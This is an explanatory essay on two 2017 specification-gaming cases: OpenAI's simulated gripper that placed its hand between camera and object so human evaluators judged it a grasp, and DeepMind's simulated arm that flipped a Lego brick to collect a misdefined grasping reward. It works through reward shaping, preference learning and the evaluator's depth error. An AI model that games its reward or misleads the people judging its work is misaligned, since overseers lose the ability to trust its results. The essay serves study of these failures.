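# Simulated Robots Retold as Real Robots Deceiving People: The OpenAI Gripper and the DeepMind Lego Brick

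## Training a simulated robot arm, and two ways it can go wrong

In 2017 two AI laboratories each described a robot arm, simulated in a physics program, that did something other than its job. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a gripper that should have grasped an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging the video. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind mentioned an arm that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it on another.

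People have retold both stories many times, sometimes leaving out the word "simulated" and sometimes adding a motive. With both changes, they become stories about real robots that deliberately trick people. Anyone who believes that version accepts three separate claims: that the robots were physical, that a person came away with a false belief, and that something intended this. One can be true without the others. A person can draw a wrong conclusion from a video of a simulated robot, and a real robot can collect reward through a loophole with nobody watching, even if neither robot is trying to influence what anyone believes.

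### Learning by trial and error

Someone might want a robot arm with a gripper, bolted to a table, to put a mug on a shelf. Programming every movement in advance works badly if the mug could be anywhere on the table. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post for general readers, describes a reinforcement learning system as "an AI that learns by trial and error".

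Many times a second, the arm's control program takes in an observation, such as the angle of each joint and the position of the mug, and outputs an action, such as a speed for each joint. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In this kind of work it is usually a neural network, which can be thought of here as a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. After each action the program also receives a number called the reward. An untrained policy makes the arm flail. Some of these movements happen to earn slightly more reward than others, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make them more likely. The arm then tries again, perhaps many thousands of times.

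Popov and colleagues write the aim down in the standard way. The policy has adjustable values θ, each action brings in a reward r, and training looks for the θ that makes

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

as large as possible. E stands for the average over all the ways an attempt could go, and γ, usually a number a little below one, makes a reward now worth slightly more than the same reward later. There is no mug in that expression, and no owner. Whatever the owner wants can reach the arm only by way of r, and if some silly movement brings in more r than the sensible one, then the silly movement is, as far as the mathematics goes, the right answer. The word "reward" should not suggest a treat that the arm looks forward to. It is a number that the training algorithm uses to decide which way to adjust the network.

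The simplest reward for the mug task is one point when the mug stands on the shelf and nothing otherwise. But random flailing almost never puts a mug on a shelf, so every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is a shaping reward, which gives extra points for partial progress. For an arm that has to reach something, Popov and colleagues suggest a reward based on the distance between the end of the arm and the target. They also warn that a shaping reward typically changes which behaviour is best. If the arm gets points for every moment its gripper is near the mug, it may score more by keeping the gripper there than by putting the mug on the shelf.

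Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, allow one exception, for shaping rewards that are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that moving away from the mug loses as much reward as moving towards it gained, so a detour earns no extra reward. In their example of shaping gone wrong, from the computer game Coast Runners, an agent steering a boat in a race got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

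### Why the arm is usually a simulation

All this practice is hard on a real machine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that two-legged robots need tens of millions of interactions before their gait is stable. On hardware, that would take months of continuous running, which would wear the parts, increase the risk of serious breakage and require a person to stand by to reset the robot. An arm on a table is at less risk from falls, but somebody still has to put the mug back after every attempt and clean up when it breaks.

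So researchers do most of this training in a physics simulator, a program that calculates, in small time steps, how forces move each part of the arm and the mug. *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) describes one such simulator, MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), as widely used in robotics and reinforcement learning. A simulator can run much faster than real time, and researchers can run many copies at once. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that the control program for an OpenAI robot hand had practised for the equivalent of a hundred years in a few days.

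In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) sum up the benefits of simulation as "safety and cheap data" and describe four steps: build a simulated scene that matches the real one, write a reward, train the policy in the simulation, and load the policy onto the robot. Their simulated arm learned to pick up a small block in ten minutes on a single graphics card, and the same policy then worked on a real arm in all 12 attempts. An engineer can therefore learn a good deal about hardware from a simulated result. The result is still a prediction, because simulators fail to reproduce many real mechanisms accurately (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025), and an experiment that stops after the third step never moves a real robot.

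Researchers routinely call a simulated arm a robot, which hides the fact that it is simulated. Popov and colleagues report a training time of under an hour "on 16 robots" in their introduction and "16 simulated robots" later, referring to the same sixteen. OpenAI's post describes an attempt "to get a robot to backflip", where the robot is a simple jumping figure in a simulator. DeepMind's post about the same project calls it "a simulated robot". The short form probably does little harm among colleagues, who can check the methods section. Someone who sees one such sentence on its own, beside a moving picture of an arm, has much less information for judging whether the robot is real.

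### A formula or a person's judgement

Somebody has to supply the reward. In the two 2017 cases, the Lego arm learned from a formula and the gripper learned from people's choices.

A formula is code that a programmer writes before training starts. In a simulator, it can read the mug's exact position, so it needs no camera or human observer. But it covers only what the programmer thought of. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the OpenAI and DeepMind posts, uses the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear what formula, computed from the robot's sensors, would capture either job, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

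Christiano and colleagues instead let people judge the behaviour. A person cannot rate every movement, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward.

For the arm with the mug, the procedure would go like this. While the arm practises, the system now and then shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. Meanwhile the reward model assigns a predicted reward to every moment of each clip. Call the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is then

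exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal totals, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the person will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The arm keeps practising against the updated model, and the person receives new clips to compare.

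OpenAI tried both sources of reward on the backflip. Its staff took two hours to write a working formula. Training the reward model required about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI thought the formula's backflip was "a lot less elegant", though it was comparing it with the result of its own method.

The reward model's only evidence about the task is what people chose after watching the video clips, and OpenAI acknowledges that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks right. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for slips and lapses of attention, but not for a mistake that everybody makes in the same direction because they all saw the same misleading view. The reward model will learn that kind of mistake as if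 it were a preference.

A reward model can also go wrong without anyone being misled. DeepMind found that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the model had to estimate rewards for situations no one had judged, and its estimates could be too high. In one ball game, the agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth without winning or losing the point.

### Gaming the rule and misleading the judge

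Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". "Reward hacking" is another common name for much the same thing. Someone who sits on the sofa and shakes a step counter until it reaches ten thousand is gaming a specification. The counter shows the right number, but the person hasn't done the exercise and knows it. Similarly, if the arm's formula gives full reward whenever the mug is off the table, the arm can get that reward by sweeping the mug onto the floor, without anyone having to believe anything false.

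Sometimes, however, the score depends on what a person believes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is told to minimise visible clutter and might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This is only specification gaming if a camera and a formula count the objects in view, but if a person looks round the room and presses a button marked "tidy", hiding things works because the person wrongly concludes that the room is tidy.

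That second arrangement allows evaluator exploitation, a form of specification gaming in which training favours a behaviour because it leads a human evaluator to misjudge it. This can happen without anybody planning it. Suppose that shoppers choose tomatoes by colour, and that a grower replants each year from whichever plants sold best. Over the years the tomatoes get redder. If redness has little to do with flavour, the grower may end up with fruit that looks much better than it tastes. The variety spread because shoppers misjudged it, even though the grower only followed the sales figures and a tomato cannot plan anything. Reinforcement learning from people's choices can work in the same way, with the policy in the place of the tomato.

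Intentional deception also requires an agent to choose its behaviour in order to make someone believe something false. A man who winds back the odometer before selling his car is thinking about what the buyer will conclude from it. If he knew that the buyer would never look at it, he would not bother. Nothing in the tomato story corresponds to that thought. According to an article on AI deception in The Conversation, a system may learn deceptive behaviour without any explicit intent to deceive. Whether such behaviour counts as deception depends on which of several competing definitions one adopts.

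Watching a video of the arm isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Suppose the arm sets the mug down in front of the shelf, where it seems from the camera's position to be on the shelf. The arm makes the same movements whether training happened to reinforce a position that people approved of or the policy somehow contains a plan about what the viewer will think. Distinguishing the cases requires knowing how the reward was produced, what the policy could observe, and whether anything in the policy represented the viewer.

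## The gripper in front of the camera: what OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's first-hand account of the gripper is three sentences and one short animation under the heading "Challenges", near the end of the 13 June 2017 post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. They write that in some domains the method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". Their example is a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead put its manipulator, the hand at the end of the arm, between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". They dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

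None of those three sentences contains the word "simulated", so someone who starts reading at "Challenges" could take the robot, object and camera for physical equipment. Several paragraphs earlier, OpenAI describes testing the method on tasks in "the simulated robotics and Atari domains" (Atari made the old video games that researchers use as test problems). In a simulator, the "camera" is only the viewpoint from which the program draws its picture. It is an inference that the gripper was simulated, but a fairly safe one, because OpenAI mentions no tests on hardware and every robot in the accompanying paper exists only in the MuJoCo simulator.

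The wording also leaves open whether the robot was trying to deceive anyone. "So that" can introduce a purpose, as in "she whispered so that he wouldn't hear", or just a result, as in "the lorry broke down, so that nobody could get past", and OpenAI's sentence can be read either way. "Trick" suggests a purpose, but the context suggests that the example illustrates a limit of human judgement. Immediately before it, OpenAI warns that evaluators who don't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback, and it links the two points with "Relatedly".

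Amodei used the same verb in an interview published five weeks later. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, asked him what progress OpenAI had made on safety. Amodei explained the new method and called it a little bit of progress on one problem. Among the problems that remained, he mentioned that "you don't want AI systems tricking you". He didn't bring up the gripper there. His example of reward hacking was the boat that circles for points, which gets its score from the game, so there is no human judge to trick.

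### A paper without a gripper

The obvious place to look for details is the paper, but Christiano and colleagues describe no grasping task. Their robot experiments start from eight standard tasks. For most of them, paid contractors compared the clips, after reading instructions that the researchers reproduce in an appendix. The contractors learned that they would be watching "an AI controlling a virtual robot", and what to look for in each task:

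| Task | What the contractors should prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper | The robot's centre moves to the right; if that is a tie, the higher centre wins |
| Walker | The same, with the centre at the joint where three limbs meet |
| Swimmer | The centre moves to the right as fast as possible |
| Cheetah | The robot moves to the right as fast as possible |
| Ant | The robot stands upright; if that is a tie, the faster one to the right wins |
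| Reacher | A green dot on the arm stays close to a red dot |
| Pendulum | The pendulum points roughly upwards |
| Double-pendulum | Both pendulums point roughly upwards and the cart stays near the middle of its track |

Reacher is the closest to the gripper because it has an arm, but the arm only has to bring one dot near another. The researchers also taught three new behaviours, none of which involves picking anything up: the backflip, running on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in the Atari racing game Enduro.

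Other versions of the paper don't add the gripper. The version that Christiano and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2017 and a revision dated February 2023 both have the same eight robot tasks and the same three new behaviours. DeepMind published its own post about the project, by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, on 12 June 2017, a day before OpenAI's. It illustrates the method's failures with the ball game in which an agent keeps a rally going for ever, and doesn't mention the gripper.

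OpenAI also made a version of the software public. *Gathering human feedback* lists its parts: a reward model, an example agent and a web page where people compare clips. The demonstrations in *rl-teacher*, a copy of this code, use Walker, Reacher, Hopper and Cheetah, and one Walker learned a kind of ballet. Programmers can therefore repeat the backflip, and OpenAI also published its hand-written formula for it. The demonstrations do not include the scene with the hand, the object and the camera.

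OpenAI attributes the gripper's behaviour to "our system", so the gripper presumably learned by the method in the paper, though perhaps with different settings. Any explanation of how it learned to block the camera's view has to start from that method.

### From a choice between clips to a reward

As in the mug example, the system fits a reward model to people's choices between short clips and trains the policy on that model's predictions. People then compare clips of the policy's new behaviour, and the process repeats.

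For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips, or 15 to 60 simulator time steps. People gave about 700 answers per task, taking three to five seconds each on average. The researchers counted a "tie" as half a vote for each clip and excluded "can't tell" answers from the data.

The formula that links votes to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden score. Here the items are clips, and a clip's score is its total predicted reward.

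Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 0 for the second. The chance that a person prefers the first clip is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Totals of 12 and 10 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. The researchers also assume that a person answers at random one time in ten, which lowers the chance to about 0.84.

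Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives both clips the same total predicted reward, the penalty is 0.69 whichever clip the person picks. If the totals are 2 and 0, the penalty is only 0.13 when the person picks the first clip, but 2.13 when the person picks the second. Each vote therefore raises the predicted rewards along the chosen clip and lowers those along the rejected one.

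The reward model's input matters a good deal for the gripper. The person watches a video, but in the robot tasks the reward model receives the same list of numbers as the policy. OpenAI's printed backflip formula, for example, takes the robot's height from the first entry in such a list. The network must therefore predict a person's choice from quantities the person never looked at. Christiano and colleagues also met this mismatch in the standard versions of their tasks, which subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed that penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see a torque.

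The system also records only which clip a person preferred, not why, so the fitting procedure has to infer which parts of the clip led to the choice. Researchers still struggle with this. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue that a choice between two clips combines competing ideas of quality into one ambiguous signal. They let people name the qualities on which they compare the robot's attempts. For the gripper, that might have separated "near the object" from "holding the object", although a person would still have had to see the difference.

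### How blocking the view could earn reward

OpenAI doesn't describe the gripper's training run. What follows is an inference from the paper's method, with invented clips and with a ball as the object. (OpenAI writes only of "items" and "the object"; the ball appears in later descriptions such as *When your AIs deceive you*.)

In the paper's robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. If the gripper's training began in the same way, the evaluators first had to compare clips of an arm waving about. In one clip, the hand might pass well to the side of the ball. In another, it might happen to drift in front of the ball and stay there for a second. Neither is a grasp, but the second looks much more like one, so a sensible person asked to pick the better attempt would choose it.

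That vote raises the predicted reward for the hand's position in front of the ball. A few dozen similar votes might bring the totals to 2 for a blocked view and 0 for a visible miss, as in the worked example. Suppose the arm really does grasp the ball at some point, and the system pairs this clip with one of a blocked view. If the two look alike from the camera's position, the evaluator presses "tie". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which makes the penalty smallest when their totals are equal. The real grasp therefore also ends up with a total of about 2, and the reward model predicts, quite accurately, that people approve of both clips.

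If two behaviours earn equal rewards, the policy will probably settle on the one that is easier to find. Holding a hand in front of a ball takes one rough movement, whereas a grasp requires the fingers to open, go round the ball and close without knocking it away. An arm that blocks the view after one second also starts collecting reward earlier than one that needs three seconds to grasp the ball, so the training algorithm favours blocking.

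The policy could do all this without any information about the camera. If its observations were like those in the paper's robot tasks, they described the arm and perhaps the ball, but not the point from which the simulator rendered the video. With a fixed camera, "between the camera and the ball" is just a place in the simulated room, say five centimetres south of the ball, and the policy could learn to go there as it might learn to go anywhere else that earned reward.

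The paper's main safeguard against bad reward models is to keep asking people for feedback during training. Otherwise, an agent can exploit situations where the model predicts too much reward, as in DeepMind's endless rally. When the agent's odd new behaviour appears in the clips, people vote against it and the predicted reward falls. But this only works for errors that a person can recognise in the clips. If the new clips come from the same camera, the evaluator will make the same mistake again and confirm the reward.

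How the system picks clips could make the problem slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Once all three models scored a blocked view above a visible miss, the system would be unlikely to show people that comparison again. The researchers call this selection rule a crude approximation and found that it hurt performance in some tasks.

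The "can't tell" button didn't catch the problem because people press it only after noticing a reason for doubt. In the Pendulum task, the instructions tell contractors to expect many "can't tells" when the pendulum is off the side of the screen, and to prefer a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen to one they cannot see. An empty screen makes it obvious that something is missing, but a hand in front of a ball looks like a hand holding a ball. The instruction to decide only on events "you actually witness in the clip" wouldn't have helped either, because an evaluator who had been fooled would sincerely report having witnessed a grasp.

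### Five centimetres of depth

A hand in front of an object is quite easy to mistake for a hand around it, because the hand looks almost the same size in both positions. OpenAI gives no distances, but suppose the ball were 100 cm from the camera and the hand stopped 5 cm short of it. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the hand would look about 5 per cent larger (100/95) than it would at the ball.

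If the hand is 10 cm wide and appears 60 pixels wide when it is at the ball, it appears about 63 pixels wide when it is 5 cm too close to the camera. The evaluator would have to notice those three extra pixels in a clip that lasts a second or two, without a correctly placed hand beside it for comparison. If the hand had missed by the same 5 cm to the left or right, it would have appeared 30 pixels out of place, which is half its width and about ten times the change caused by a miss along the camera's line of sight.

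A person standing next to a real table could also judge depth from the slightly different views of their two eyes, or by leaning to one side and watching near things shift against far ones. Neither is possible with a flat video from a fixed viewpoint. The evaluator can still see near things hiding far ones, but this doesn't help much, because some of the fingers also cover part of the ball in a proper grasp. The evaluator can tell that at least part of the hand is in front of the ball, but not how far in front.

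The video contained very little information about the one distance the answer depended on, so a more attentive evaluator might have done no better.

### What the white lines changed

OpenAI reports that the white lines were there to help the evaluators estimate depth, but doesn't explain how people used them. Lines at known places in a scene generally let a viewer judge distance without relying on how big an object looks, as road markings do for drivers. If stripes crossed the table every 5 cm and the camera looked down at an angle, a hand that came down 5 cm short would be one stripe too near. The evaluator could then compare two positions against the stripes instead of trying to notice a 5 per cent difference in size.

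On the account above, better depth cues would change the votes. An evaluator who could see the gap would choose a real grasp over a blocked view instead of pressing "tie". The blocked view might then tie with the visible miss. With a total of 2 for the grasp and 0 for each of the other two, the model predicts a 0.88 chance that a person prefers the grasp to the blocked view, so training would favor the harder movement. The learning algorithm would not need to change, because the fault was in the information the evaluator had.

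In the paper's method, the reward model fits all the votes cast so far, so votes from before the change would still count in favour of blocking until enough new ones outweighed them. OpenAI doesn't mention whether it discarded the old votes, restarted training or carried on. It claims only to have addressed "this particular problem", and it shows no footage of the arm grasping properly afterwards.

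The animation illustrates the failure, but it also includes the white lines that OpenAI describes as the remedy. Either the arm was still blocking the view after the lines were added, or somebody recreated the old behaviour with the lines in place. In both cases, the animation may not match what the evaluators saw when they made their mistake. Readers who think they would have spotted the problem may be looking at an easier picture than the evaluators had.

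### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI could have recorded as much about the gripper as it did about the backflip. For the backflip, the post and the paper together give the number of choices, how long they took, the amount of simulated practice, the robot (Hopper) and who judged (the researchers themselves). They give none of these details for the gripper.

OpenAI refers only to "evaluators", in the plural, but who they were would affect how one reads the story. In the paper, contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm judged most of the standard robot tasks, but one of the researchers judged Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. Inexperience may have played a part if a contractor with a two-sentence description of the task mistook the blocked view for a grasp, but the picture must have been very misleading if it fooled one of the researchers. OpenAI quotes none of the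 evaluators and doesn't explain how anyone found out that the arm wasn't holding anything.

OpenAI also doesn't report how many comparisons the policy was trained on or how often the behaviour arose. A policy that blocked the view after 50 comparisons might have stopped doing so by 500, if a few clips had happened to show the gap. If it still blocked the view after several thousand, the behaviour would be harder to train away. The phrase "in some domains" suggests that the researchers saw this kind of behaviour more than once, but they describe only one example, which could come from a single training run. That would not be unusual for this project, since each result with real human feedback in the paper's robot experiments comes from one run, while the results with computer-generated feedback are averages over five.

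The most important omission is probably what the policy observed. The suggestion that it had no information about the camera is based on the paper's other robot tasks. If the gripper's policy received the camera's picture as input, as the Atari agents received the game's screen, it could have learned to cover the ball in that picture, wherever the camera was.

Moving the camera would have helped to tell these possibilities apart, but OpenAI reports no such test. Someone could have shifted the viewpoint a quarter of the way round the table and run the trained policy again without further training. If the policy had only learned to go to a particular spot near the ball, the hand would still go there, and the new view would show the gap between the hand and the ball. If the hand moved to block the new view as well, the policy must have been using some information about where the camera was.

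## The flipped Lego brick: what DeepMind recorded

The reward for DeepMind's Lego arm was calculated from the positions of the bricks, taken directly from the simulator. No human evaluator judged the arm's behaviour, so moving the camera would have made no difference. Popov and colleagues published the work in April 2017, two months before OpenAI described the gripper. They mention the flip in part of one sentence, in a list of problems they had while designing the reward.

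### Two bricks and seven and a half seconds

The arm had to pick up one brick and stack it on another. Popov and colleagues built the scene in MuJoCo, with a model of the Jaco, a commercial robot arm, and two Duplo bricks, the large Lego bricks for small children. The arm had nine degrees of freedom, meaning the policy could move nine joints separately, including those in the fingers. An attempt lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The policy received the bricks' positions as numbers, so it did not have to find them in an image.

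The simplest reward for this task is 1 for every step in which the first brick sits on the second, and 0 otherwise. When Popov and colleagues tried it with both bricks starting on the table, the arm learned nothing, for the same reason as in the mug example. They therefore added shaping rewards for the earlier stages:

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside an invisible box around the first brick | 0.125 |
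| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on top of the second | 1.0 |

At each step the arm gets only the reward for the latest stage it has reached, so it earns 1.0 for a stacked brick rather than the 1.375 it would get if the rewards were added together.

The fullest version of the reward also rises smoothly between stages. As the hand approaches the first brick, the reward climbs from 0 towards 0.125, and as the lifted brick approaches its place on the second, it climbs from 0.25 towards 0.5. Both slopes use the expression

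1 − tanh²(w·d),

where d is the remaining distance and w is a constant that sets how quickly the reward fades. At d = 0 the expression equals 1. At a distance where w·d = 1 it equals about 0.42, so a lifted brick that far from its place earns 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.36.

In the full reward as printed, the term that should guide the lifted brick to the second brick contains the hand's position instead of the second brick's. This is presumably a misprint, because the definition a few lines earlier has the correct position, and a reward for bringing the hand closer to a brick it already holds wouldn't guide the arm anywhere.

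### A height that stood in for a grip

The grasping reward uses the brick's height as a proxy for grasping. In their table of rewards, Popov and colleagues state the assumption that a brick can only be 3 cm above the table if the arm is holding it. That seems reasonable for a brick on an otherwise empty table, but the program has to measure height from one particular point on the brick, and the top, middle and bottom are at different heights.

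Popov and colleagues report that the arm flipped the brick because it got a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". The mistake is like putting a sticker on the sole of a shoe and assuming that the shoe is off the floor whenever the sticker is. This works while the shoe is upright, but turning the shoe over raises the sticker several centimetres while the shoe is still on the floor.

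They did not publish the faulty formula, and their appendix does not make clear which point on the brick they used in the end. It defines the quantity only as the height of the first brick above the table. Krakovna and colleagues identify the faulty point as the brick's bottom face. This fits the flip, because the bottom face rises most when a brick turns upside down.

The same sentence lists two other failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was no use for stacking. Popov and colleagues don't describe the grip, but fingers curled under the brick, for example, would lift it and then get in the way when it had to go down on the other one. In the other, the arm didn't stack the bricks because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Both failures are ordinary consequences of rewarding the stages of a task separately,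 not tricks. Popov and colleagues present the flip as another failure of this kind and link to a video that shows examples.

### Flipping paid less than stacking

The printed values suggest that flipping the brick did not earn the most reward, even though the arm flipped it. The following sums are an illustration, since the faulty reward may have had different values. They also assume that a flipped brick kept earning the grasping reward for as long as it lay there.

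An arm that flips the brick by step 30 collects 0.25 for each of the remaining 120 steps, or 30. An arm that stacks the brick by step 45 collects at least 105 over the remaining 105 steps, plus whatever it earned on the way. If the smooth slope also applied to a flipped brick, flipping would earn more than 30, but at most 120 × 0.5 = 60. Popov and colleagues note that policies with an average total above 100 stack reliably, which is consistent with the figure for stacking.

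Even if later rewards are discounted, stacking still earns more than flipping unless the discount is very steep. Stacking gives four times as much reward per step but starts 15 steps later, so flipping earns more only if γ, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay, is below about 0.91. At a more usual value of 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 13 for flipping and 41 for stacking.

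So stacking earned more reward, but only for an arm that could already do it. A half-trained policy that stacked the brick one time in four, and earned nothing when it failed, would average about 26, less than the 30 for a reliable flip. It would have to succeed more than 29 per cent of the time for trying to stack to earn more on average.

The training method makes this sort of trap easy to fall into. Popov and colleagues extended an algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, or DDPG, which trains a second network, the critic, beside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come if the arm makes a certain movement in a certain situation. The policy adds some random noise to its movements, the program stores what happened, and training pulls the critic's estimate for each stored step towards

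r + γQ,

where r is the reward at that step and Q is the critic's estimate for the next one. Training then adjusts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly.

If the hand happens to knock the brick over and the faulty formula gives a reward of 0.25, that reward is stored. With γ at 0.99, the critic's estimate for a brick that stays flipped settles where Q = 0.25 + 0.99Q, which gives 25. For a stacked brick, with a reward of 1, the same calculation gives 100. The critic has plenty of evidence about flipping, but it can't learn the value of 100 until the arm has stacked a brick at least once, because no stored step before then contains a reward of 1.

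Runs in which the grasping reward presumably worked as intended give this explanation some support. With rewards for grasping and stacking only, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it then stopped improving. It kept receiving 0.25 per step for holding the brick up, although it could have received 1.0 for putting the brick down in the right place. When every attempt began with both bricks on the table, the arm progressed from grasping to stacking only with the full reward, which increased smoothly as the first brick got closer to the second. A policy can evidently stay at 0.25 without exploiting a loophole if nothing leads it to the larger reward.

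### The description from 2020

Most people who know the story have probably not read Popov and colleagues' paper. Krakovna and colleagues featured the flip much more prominently, as the first worked example in DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming. They describe a task in which a red block should end up on a blue one, with a reward based on the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block. The agent "simply flipped over the red block to collect the reward".

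This sounds as if more height meant more reward. One reader took it that way and asked why the arm didn't put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face even further. One of the post's authors replied that the arm received a fixed reward for grasping if the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Balancing an upside-down brick on the other one would have been a harder way to get the same reward. The author agreed that the description made the reward sound proportional to height and promised to note it for a later version. DeepMind's copy of the post still had the original wording in July 2026.

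The size of a Duplo brick shows why the difference matters. Clark, in *FAQ / Build / dimensions*, gives the height of an ordinary Lego brick as 9.6 mm, plus 1.7 mm for the studs on top. Duplo bricks are twice the size, according to LEGO, so a Duplo brick should be about 19.2 mm high, or 22.6 mm with its studs. The red brick's bottom face is therefore about 19.2 mm above the table when the brick sits properly on the blue one, and about 22.6 mm when it lies upside down on the table, resting on its studs. A reward proportional only to that height would be larger for flipping the brick than for stacking it, and twice as large for the reader's upside-down tower as for the flip. With a fixed bonus for grasping and a separate, larger reward for stacking, the proper stack gets the highest reward by a wide margin.

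The 2020 description also puts the mistake in the wrong part of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call a high bottom face "the stated objective", as though the designers had tried to define stacking this way. In the original paper, the error was in a shaping reward for the stage before stacking, and stacking had its own condition.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a more complete definition of stacking would require the top face of the red block to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The condition that Popov and colleagues printed covers the second requirement but not explicitly the first. It checks whether a point near the centre of the first brick is close enough to where it would be in a finished stack, but not which way up the brick is. By the measurements above, a brick resting upside down on the other's studs would have its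 centre about 7 mm too high. Whether the condition would rule that out depends on the tolerance, which the appendix doesn't give.

### Would a real brick reach three centimetres?

The author's reply raises a new problem. If the simulated bricks had the dimensions of real Duplo bricks, the bottom face of a brick turned upside down on the table would be 22.6 mm high, more than 7 mm short of the 3 cm that was supposed to earn the reward.

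A brick on its side has a slightly better chance of triggering the reward. *LEGO® brick dimensions*, an unofficial calculator, gives the width of a standard brick with two rows of studs as 15.8 mm, and doubling that for Duplo gives 31.6 mm. One edge of the bottom face would then be just above the reward threshold, though the middle of that face would be only about 16 mm up. So a reference point at the edge or corner of the brick could have triggered the reward partway through a flip, but a brick that has turned over completely should not have earned anything.

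The figures do not fit, so at least one detail in the usual account must be wrong. The simulated bricks may have been larger than real ones, or the threshold may have been lower when the mistake occurred. The reference point may also have been slightly outside the brick, since a programmer can attach a marker anywhere in a simulator. Or perhaps the arm kept hold of the brick after turning it and raised it a centimetre or so, still much less than the 3 cm lift the designers wanted. None of this casts doubt on the flip itself, which Popov and colleagues reported and filmed. But the reply's explanation, a fixed bonus above 3 cm and an upside-down brick on the table, can't be quite right for bricks of normal size.

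The same measurements fit much better with the failure in which the arm kept collecting the grasping reward instead of stacking the bricks. In a finished stack, the upper brick's centre is 28.8 mm above the table and its bottom face is 19.2 mm above it. Both are below 3 cm, the height at which the grasping reward stopped, so whichever point the program used, the arm would have had to lower the brick past that height before the bricks were fully together. Under the published reward function, the reward could fall from nearly 0.5 to 0.125 just before it jumped to 1. An arm that had never completed a stack would get more reward by hovering above the second brick.

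### The policies that did stack

Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to stack the bricks. They tested their trained policies from 1,000 random starting positions per task. The arm grasped the brick in 99.2 per cent of trials, stacked a brick it was already holding in 98.2 per cent, and completed the whole task from the table in 95.5 per cent.

Besides improving the rewards, the researchers changed where the attempts began. In some experiments, some attempts started with the brick already in the gripper, so the arm could practise the last stage before it had learned the earlier ones. In others, a controller that could already do the task performed a random number of steps before the learning policy took over. Some of these attempts began just before the stack was complete, so even a clumsy policy could occasionally finish it and receive a reward of 1.

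With this second kind of start, the arm learned the task from the simplest reward, 1 for a stack and 0 for anything else. It needed about a million steps of 50 milliseconds each, which is roughly 14 hours of simulated movement, or 52 minutes for each of 16 simulated arms working at once. This reward gives no credit for grasping, so a flipped brick scores 0 wherever its height is measured. The method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

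Popov and colleagues do not report how they fixed the faulty reference point, how many training runs ended in flipping, or which combination of reward and starting positions produced the 95.5 per cent. The flip was a minor problem on the way to their result, so they gave it little space.

### Where a physical robot comes into it

The arm and the brick were simulated, but a hurried reader of the paper could think they were real, because the simulated arm copies one that stood in DeepMind's laboratory and the researchers measure training time in "robots", sometimes without the word "simulated". They also discuss at several points how to obtain the reward on real hardware, for example with a contact sensor on the second brick.

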